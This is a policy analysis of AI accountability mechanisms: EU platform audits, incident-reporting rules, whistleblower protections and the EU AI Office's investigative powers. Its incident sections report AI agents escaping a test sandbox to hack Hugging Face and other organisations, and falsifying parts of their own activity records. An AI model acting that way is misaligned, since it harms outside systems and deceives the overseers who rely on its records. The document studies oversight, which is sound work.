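KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second year of audits. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. But a service could receive a negative overall opinion even if it met nearly all its obligations. Of the conclusions on individual obligations, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative.

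The share of negative conclusions had been 11% the year before. It fell from roughly 63% to 19% for the public advertisement archives that platforms must keep, and to zero for the systems that recommend content. It rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it. More lenient auditing alone would probably not have produced both the falls and the rise, so some platforms likely fixed problems between the two rounds.

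It is unclear how much of this the audits caused. There was no comparison group, four of the services were new to the regime, and the European Commission was investigating several platforms at the same time. The counting method also affects the results. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service, but its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every obligation in that article. KPMG is also one of the auditors and has an interest in the regime's success. Solarova and Pecher (2026) start their study of the reports from the premise that little is known about whether these audits secure compliance.

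The duties most relevant to frontier AI are to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. Auditors were least certain about these duties. In the second year, they reached no conclusion for about 18% of services on the main risk assessment duties, and for 17% on reducing the risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-year reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented its process. At least three of them recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment. To say that a particular feature should have had one, an auditor would have had to decide how much risk was too much, and the law set no benchmark.

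Many of the missing conclusions were deliberate. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and all three belong to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold conclusions on duties the Commission is already investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first year, auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of open investigations. The practice is prudent for auditors, but it leaves the Commission without a second opinion on the cases that worry it most.

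One auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the advice and gave X negative conclusions on its systemic risk duties while the Commission was investigating them. FTI found, among other things, that X could not produce a separate assessment it claimed to have of the risks from its use of data. X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation and legal uncertainty. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. By KPMG's count, X's second report contains no negative conclusions. Only X and AliExpress, out of the original 19, changed auditors, so this is not yet a common tactic, but nothing in the law prevents it.

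A platform can also keep its auditor and ignore its findings. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that users would move to less safe sites. On elections, Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change between the platforms' first and second sets of risk reports. The clearest progress in 2026 followed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. Most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines, which gives an auditor something more concrete to check.

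### Who picks the auditor, and who checks the work

| Scheme | Who chooses and pays | Who checks the auditor | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer | Nobody routinely | Nothing under this law; possible discrimination claims |
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The regulator, mostly on paper | Fine or closure in law, but the regulator distrusted the reports |
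| Gujarat, trial | Random assignment; a central fund pays | Engineers who retake 20% of readings | The same penalties, with more reliable readings behind them |
| EU platforms | The platform | Nobody routinely | A published response; the Commission may investigate and fine |

The schemes fail at different stages. In New York, many audits never happened or never became public. In Gujarat's ordinary system, the audits happened but too many were false. The EU's auditors find faults, and platforms seem to correct the routine ones. But a platform that disputes a finding about a central part of its business can wait for the Commission to act.

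### What this suggests for frontier developers

Applying these results to AI is inference, because nobody has tested any of the arrangements on a frontier developer.

Illinois's SB 315 most resembles the ordinary system in Gujarat, because the developer chooses and pays its auditor and the law has no provision for rechecking any of the work. An auditor could protect next year's contract by calling a skipped biological weapons test immaterial. If it refused, the developer could switch auditors, as X did. The small number of developers might help a little, since the press would notice if one of eight companies dropped a critical auditor.

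New York's problem with scope should be much smaller under SB 315. The law's coverage depends on computing power and revenue, and there are so few large developers that officials can ask each one for its report. But redactions could recreate null compliance within a report, because readers could not always tell whether the auditor found no problems or the findings were redacted.

The draft federal law relies on licensing auditors. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates, yet more than a quarter of their audits contained a false pass, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to check. A licence would probably matter more if the licensing body regularly repeated parts of the audit. California's proposed ASSURE Act is closer to the arrangement tested in the Gujarat trial, because the state would assign evaluators and developers couldn't choose a lenient one. Their work would still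 need rechecking, since state-appointed evaluators can also be careless.

With only eight audits a year, rechecking a random fifth of them would mean rechecking one or two. Rechecking a fifth of the findings in every audit would be better. Suppose an auditor clears a developer on 40 commitments and three of those findings are false. A second team that rechecks eight findings at random has about a 50% chance of catching at least one false one, which should worry an auditor that could lose its licence. The team could easily confirm the date on an outside tester's report. Repeating a test of a model is harder, because the developer must keep the same version available, which OpenAI did not do for METR's investigation.

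State officials should also expect auditors to withhold conclusions once the Attorney General opens an investigation. Guidance could call for auditors to report the facts they found even when they give no opinion. OpenAI will face a similar problem in Europe, because the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The European audits will cover OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act, which are separate from the AI Act's rules for models.

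The Gujarat result also depended on how the regulator responded to accurate audit reports. Plants cut their pollution because they could lose their electricity if a reading was far above the limit. With a perfectly honest auditor, the state would almost certainly learn of the skipped biological weapons test, but a $1 million fine would be too small to deter the company unless the publicity also drove away customers or investors.

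## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A yearly audit may uncover a dangerous event months after it happened. An incident report should reach a public authority within days, while there is still time to limit the damage or warn other developers. Reports also cost the government little, because the company does the investigating. But the company is also the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident.

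### From an event to a report

Suppose an AI agent that helps run a chemical plant ignores an instruction to stop, opens a valve and burns a technician. The model's developer must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident" under California's SB 53. Loss of control of a model qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury, so this incident probably does, although a lawyer could dispute whether one ignored instruction amounts to loss of control.

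The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the statute's text, reproduced on the legal website Counsel Stack, the report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If the valve could open again and kill someone, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

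Officials then triage the reports, deciding which need attention first. The emergency office must review every report from a developer. Members of the public can also use its confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, but the office can choose whether to review their reports. It may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. It has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It could alert a workplace safety regulator to the valve but probably couldn't order the developer to disconnect the agent.

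The public learns the least from incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report containing only anonymised, aggregated information. With perhaps five to eight companies covered, almost any useful detail would identify the company involved, so officials will be tempted to leave such detail out.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
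|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
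| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

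Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template as the other two state laws, with the state's emergency management agency receiving the reports.

The European deadlines depend on the kind of harm, so the reports that matter most for public safety arrive first. Article 73 also gives the national authority seven days to take appropriate measures after receiving a report, whereas SB 53 sets no deadline for a response. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents do not necessarily fall into that category. The code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code specifies how many days that means.

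### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking an OpenAI test of hacking ability with their usual safeguards switched off. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California State Assembly's background paper for a hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

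Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days after Hugging Face had shut it down. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a lawsuit over the incident, notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The public therefore found out because the victim had good security and was willing to disclose the breach. A company with worse security might not have noticed the attack, and one worried about its customers might have kept quiet.

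SB 53's reporting system played no part in this. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The office was clearly right about most of the definition. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured. Nobody had stolen or tampered with a model in a way that hurt anyone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also meets the definition, but the law uses that term only for far greater dangers.

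The clause on deception is harder, because it requires only a materially higher risk of catastrophe, not actual harm. METR's investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the Institute for Law & AI quotes the exclusion as applying to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, which is different from deceiving OpenAI. The state could still reasonably have decided that this minor falsification did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Neither statement settles the question, because Snow spoke before the investigators published their findings in late August, and the spokesperson's explanation concerns cybersecurity incidents in general. The Assembly's background paper leaves deception out of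 its summary of what companies must report.

California's deadline would have been too late to be useful even with a clearer trigger. If the incident had qualified and the 15 days had run from 21 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 5 August, two weeks after the incident became public. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 24 July. Under the EU code, which OpenAI has signed, the intrusion was arguably a serious cybersecurity breach that had to be reported within five days.

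### The case for a lower threshold

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. ARI, a campaign group, had predicted this difficulty eight months earlier in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated".

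The emergency office has a point about cybersecurity, since the state would learn nothing about AI from a report of a laptop stolen from an AI company. But at Hugging Face, the intruder was the model. A rule could separate the two cases by requiring a report whenever a model acts outside the limits its developer set and affects someone else's systems, even if no one is hurt.

Such events turned out to be fairly common. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told the August hearing that OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to search 141,000 of its test logs. It found three cases of its models breaking into real organisations' systems, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic halted the testing and notified the organisations. Meta also disclosed incidents, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents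 to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not made public. California says in its November lawsuit that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Anthropic's search is the best evidence in this episode that incident reports can change practice. A competitor's disclosure led Anthropic to find three intrusions it had missed and to stop the tests that caused them. Neither step involved a statute, but a law requiring such disclosures would make responses like Anthropic's more likely.

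In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced in December, would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, republished from CalMatters). Wiener, who said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53, now supports amending it. Newsom's administration has also sent the legislature dozens of recommendations.

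The lower casualty threshold gets the most attention, but the Hugging Face intrusion, which caused no casualties, would have been covered by the requirement to disclose loss of control instead. That requirement would also generate many reports. If eight developers each had 80 incidents a year, the emergency office would receive 640 reports, or two to three every working day, and most would probably describe an agent that did something odd but harmless. Ziosi and colleagues count the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

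Requiring prompt reports only when a model affects somebody outside the company could keep the number of reports manageable. Large developers already send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They could list contained incidents in that summary, so that officials could look for patterns without opening a file on each one.

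### What public records can and can't show

If companies don't report incidents, researchers have to rely on the ones that become public anyway. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. From 1,365 records, it kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to oversight of AI systems already in use. Excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes left 480 incidents.

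They then checked each incident, mostly automatically, against nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American risk framework. For the AI Act's duty to monitor a product after sale, for example, they combined information on how the incident had come to light with a search for words about monitoring. They then classified the incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

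In 370 of the 480 incidents (77.1%), the researchers found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act describes. They also found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the cases where the duty to report serious incidents would have been relevant. Internal monitoring detected only 24 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and litigants found the other 456.

None of this establishes that a company broke the law. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest, after every incident in the sample, and they don't cover AI products that are not high-risk. News stories may also omit monitoring that existed. A journalist might write only about a rejected applicant, even if the company logged every decision its hiring software made, investigated the complaint the same day and sent a report to its regulator. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their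 coding is no substitute for a legal judgement and that missing documentation may reflect a gap in reporting. But calling those incidents "non-compliant" is still likely to mislead readers who see only the headline figure.

The study's most striking result is also weaker than it looks. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the monitoring duty, against about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). They warn that the internal group is small and probably comes from unusually well-run companies. A more basic problem is that they used the method of detection to help decide whether monitoring existed. An incident caught by a company's monitoring was therefore likely to count as evidence of monitoring, so some of the gap comes from the definition.

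The finding about who detects incidents is more useful, but it covers only incidents that became public. Companies have little reason to publicise problems they catch and fix themselves, so such problems seldom reach the database. Regulators therefore can't learn from the 5% figure what share of all incidents companies detect. Compulsory reports could supply that information.

### Reporting rules in twenty jurisdictions

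Most governments have even less to work with than California. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the rules of the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that influence how companies use AI but have no frontier developer of their own. It records both rules and confirmed gaps, based on a provision-by-provision reading of the primary texts as of 30 July 2026. Its four subjects are incident reporting, risk assessment, model testing and prohibitions.

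Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and 11 covered all four, but only five had more than one provision on every subject. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies and proposals.

Reporting duties mostly relied on rules and channels that predated general-purpose AI, and they applied to whoever those rules already covered. For example, a bank that must report failures of its computer systems might have to report one caused by a chatbot, while the company that trained the underlying model would not have to report anything. The financial regulator would learn only of a failure at one bank. If nine other firms using the same model had similar problems and reported them to nine other authorities, the authorities might not connect the cases.

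The largest economies have similar gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act, by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither law provides a way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. It also found that neither requires near misses to be reported or allows a case to be escalated because the harm would be irreversible. For AI models, the lack of near-miss reporting is probably the most serious gap, since regulators have no catastrophes to learn from.

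### Whether a report should bring immunity

A company that reports an incident gives the government evidence against itself. The theory of self-reporting suggests offering a reduced penalty in return, and some regulators go further and offer immunity.

The best-known example is in aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew since 1976. It removes the names before sharing the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the Federal Aviation Administration finds out about it some other way. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The system works partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish the people who report.

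Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, within days if they are serious. It publishes data with the companies' names, gives them no immunity for reporting, and can fine them if they fail to report.

These approaches suit different events. A serious crash usually has outside witnesses, such as another driver, a police officer or a hospital, so a company that leaves something out of its report risks getting caught, as Cruise did. When two aircraft pass too close without colliding, the crews may be the only people who know, and a threat of punishment would mainly discourage them from reporting it.

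A loss of control inside an AI laboratory is much more like the near miss. Suppose that reporting one would cost a developer $5 million in lost customers and legal fees, and that a developer that stays silent has a 10% chance of being exposed, in which case it loses the same $5 million and pays a fine. Silence is then cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $45 million. But if the authority keeps the report confidential and reporting costs only $100,000, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is enough, because silence costs an average of $600,000. In this example, confidentiality encourages reporting more than a forty-fold increase in the fine would.

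Keeping incidents secret makes it harder for other developers to learn from them. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI's incident was public. An AI regulator could get some of the same benefit by sending other developers a description of what went wrong without naming the company. With only eight AI companies, compared with thousands of pilots, developers would often guess whose incident it was. That matters less if only other developers and officials receive the description.

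In January 2025, an Indian government subcommittee proposed that a national database of AI incidents should not begin as an enforcement tool or aim to penalise people who report. This should make companies less afraid to report, but it gives them no reason to disclose incidents they would rather hide. India's cybersecurity rules are stricter. Since 2022, they have required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours, and organisations that fail to report can face penalties.

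SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and penalizes companies that fail to report, but it grants no immunity. That seems right for incidents that harm outsiders, since immunity would let a company escape the consequences of a reckless release by reporting it. For contained near misses, the information gained from a narrow immunity would probably outweigh the lost deterrence. The immunity could bar penalties based on a prompt and complete report while letting the state use evidence it found elsewhere. A company would lose this protection if it had lied or had ignored the same fault before. The condition on repeated faults matters because a company that reports 80 similar incidents has evidently not fixed the cause.

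### Who can speak up

Employees may know about incidents their company has decided not to report and breaches that don't count as incidents. Two accounts differ on whom SB 53 protects for speaking up.

The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the drafting of SB 53 in December 2025, reported that the law protects only employees in narrow safety roles, and generally only after somebody has been hurt. The Institute for Law & AI reads the law more broadly. California's general labour law already protects any employee who tells a government agency about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law, and that now includes breaches of SB 53. On this reading, an ordinary engineer at the company that skipped its biological weapons test could safely tell the Attorney General that it had broken its own framework. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety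 incidents are also protected if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken any law.

The Institute's reading fits the statute better, since a danger lies in the future. But the additional protection is narrow. The law does not make clear which employees qualify. They might be a few specialists, or they might include everyone who works on information security, because protecting a model from theft is also a safety task. The danger must also meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, so an employee who expected 49 deaths would not be covered. The law requires only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, so Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy exaggerated a little when she told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Still, a cautious engineer will not want to depend on a court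 agreeing that the cause was reasonable.

The law does not protect contractors. An early draft covered them, but they were removed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This gap is serious in the skipped-test example, because the outside team running the test would be the most certain that it never finished, and they depend on the company for future work.

AI companies had argued for limits. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people were protected, more of them might abuse the protection and expose trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, but confidential reporting can address it without limiting who is protected. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public records requests, so a contractor could disclose a secret to the state without giving it to a competitor. The Public Press also found that federal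 laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Companies in those industries have still protected their trade secrets adequately.

New York relies on its existing labour law, which protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" without requiring 50 potential victims. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this protection also covers contractors.

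### What a whistleblower risks

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in about ten minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a larger threat. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, and a court can order the employer to stop retaliating. The damages an employee could win are less certain. The Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the statute's lack of compensatory and punitive damages will lead to more litigation over remedies.

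For many employees, their shares are the most valuable thing at stake. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. According to the Public Press, SB 53 protects pay and benefits but doesn't mention clawbacks of equity. An employee with $3 million in shares might therefore recover lost salary in court but still be much poorer because the company took back the shares.

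The law's most practical innovation may be the internal channel that every large frontier developer must provide, which covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the employee each month on its response and tell its board about disclosures every quarter, so directors can't easily claim later that they knew nothing. An employee who gets no satisfactory answer can go to the Attorney General. However, protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a stricter standard than the good faith needed to use the channel. An employee who sends an honest but poorly supported warning may therefore have no claim under the section if the company identifies them.

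It is also unclear what happens after a tip reaches the state. The Attorney General can sue over a breach of the law but has no clear mandate to act on a danger when no law has been broken. If an OpenAI employee had called in June to warn that the agents might escape, the state could have listened and perhaps asked questions, but SB 53 gave it no obvious way to stop the test.

### Channels to the EU's AI Office

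In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a secure online tool for reporting suspected breaches by developers of general-purpose models. Users can write anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI regrets the lack of similar protection for families in California, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

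The right to make a formal complaint is narrower. A company that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the rules. That company is well placed to notice missing documentation, but it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't replace. Everyone else can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which may have to pass the complaint on.

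The directive also protects people who report breaches, whereas California's additional protection covers some dangers that involve no breach. In Europe, an employee who thinks a developer has met every requirement of the AI Act but is about to release something dangerous might not be protected for reporting it.

The directive protects whistleblowers from dismissal through the national laws of EU member states, but most people who train and test the leading American models work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but would probably have to rely on California law if the company found out. Anonymity offers limited protection, because a tip detailed enough to start an investigation may describe a test that only a few people knew about.

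## How the EU's AI Office investigates model developers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, acting for the European Commission, has had legal powers to investigate developers of general-purpose AI models, which it can use to check tips. The developers' duties took effect a year earlier, although the law firm WSGR notes that developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

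### From a conversation to a recall

Suppose the company that skipped its biological weapons test also sells the model in Europe. Because the model is among the most capable, the AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", including the risk that it helps somebody build such a weapon. The table lists the Office's options from mildest to most severe.

| Step | What the Office can do | What the provider can contest |
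|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Ask questions and suggest changes | Any point, informally; there is no decision to appeal |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | The deadline, with reasons; the disclosure of business secrets |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, alone or with outside experts | An expert's independence; the decision on access, in court |
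| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or steps to reduce a systemic risk | The need for the measure; it can offer commitments instead |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | The same points, and then the decision itself in court |

The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice". In these dialogues, officials might ask a company's safety staff whether an outside team finished its test. The staff could decline to answer, but the Office would then probably send a formal request.

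Refusing a formal request or answering it falsely is punishable even if the model turns out to be harmless. The Office depends on the company for almost everything it knows about the missing test, so a company with something to hide would otherwise gain by staying silent. A guilty company would still refuse if refusing cost at most $200 million and an honest answer would prove a breach and bring a $600 million fine. Article 101 of the Act sets the same ceiling of 3% of turnover for refusals and other breaches, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a cap of 1% for refusals. A refusal is also much easier to prove than a badly managed biological risk.

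The Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow it as much access as the company's own employees have. This can include the source code and the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves). The Office can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal which tests the evaluators ran. In this case, the evaluators could run the missing biological weapons test themselves.

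METR's investigators had far less access at OpenAI, where they could not search the company's systems or question a model it had deactivated. An EU evaluation could still face the second problem, because the procedural rules contain no explicit power to make a developer preserve a model.

If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Office can require stronger safeguards. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can make those commitments legally binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases.

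Before fining the company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can read most of the Commission's file. It can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court.

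The Office doesn't have to take these steps in order. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely at first sight, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Developers must also tell officials once they know that a model in development will be among the most capable, according to the European Commission's FAQ. The EU could therefore block a dangerous release, a power SB 53 does not give California, but only if the Office learned of the missing test in time.

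### Extra powers over chatbots and other AI systems

The European Union's amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. Its new enforcement powers apply to AI systems, such as chatbots, not to the models underneath them. They cover the same systems as the AI Office's own sandbox would, chiefly products that a developer builds on its own model. Exceptions among these products include systems for critical infrastructure, courts, law enforcement and border control, where national authorities usually remain in charge.

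Officials can enter an operator's business premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. If the operator obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission, but the judge may check only whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, not whether it is necessary. The power to enter covers premises in the EU, so inspectors could search an American developer's European office but not its laboratory in San Francisco. They can also inspect remotely, which may be more useful when the evidence is on a server.

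A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Office can make binding. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them or used misleading information to get them accepted. If a company refuses to cooperate or correct a breach, the Office can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion would pay up to about $2.7 million a day. At that rate, the total would exceed the $50 million that the head start was worth in the earlier example in under three weeks. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to fix a problem quickly, whereas a single fine may come years later.

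The maximum fine for a false answer about an AI system is 1% of turnover, a third of the maximum for most breaches. This leaves some of the incentive to lie that Article 101 avoids for models.

Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the new powers mainly help enforce the Act's bans and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. But an inspection of a chatbot could also uncover documents about the model it runs on. The Office may use what it finds only to enforce the AI Act, but since the Act also covers models, the Office could probably use those documents in a case about the model.

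### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

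The Commission questioned some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. It asked how they would prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

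Some reports, including TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), give "more than 30" as the total for copyright and safety combined. Virkkunen applied the figure to copyright and did not name the companies that received safety questions.

Virkkunen said that some advanced developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. This resembles Harrington's division of firms into two groups, with lighter scrutiny for those that cooperate. According to Christoph, the Commission similarly promises in its guidelines to place more trust in developers that sign the voluntary code of practice, and to send more numerous and detailed requests to those that don't, such as Meta.

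In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had hacked other organisations, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

The Commission requested additional information in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

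Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Some outlets had already called the October requests an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

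As of 6 December 2026, the only visible result of these powers was paperwork. The Commission had announced no finding against a model developer, and there was no public evidence that any developer had changed or delayed a release because of the powers. Anthropic halted some tests over the summer, but it did so after OpenAI's disclosure and before the October requests.

### When a model escapes during a test

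A formal case against either company would have to overcome the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, because both companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers disagree on the answer.

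Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for a model already on sale, because its developer has a continuing duty to assess its risks, and an escape during a later test is evidence about the product customers are using. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two that attacked Hugging Face. The case against OpenAI may therefore depend on whether Sol was on the EU market at the time.

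The exemption is harder to avoid for an unreleased prototype. If the courts applied it to prototypes, the Office could still question a developer about its released models but would have little power over accidents with unreleased ones, even though those accidents may be the best warning of what the next product could do.

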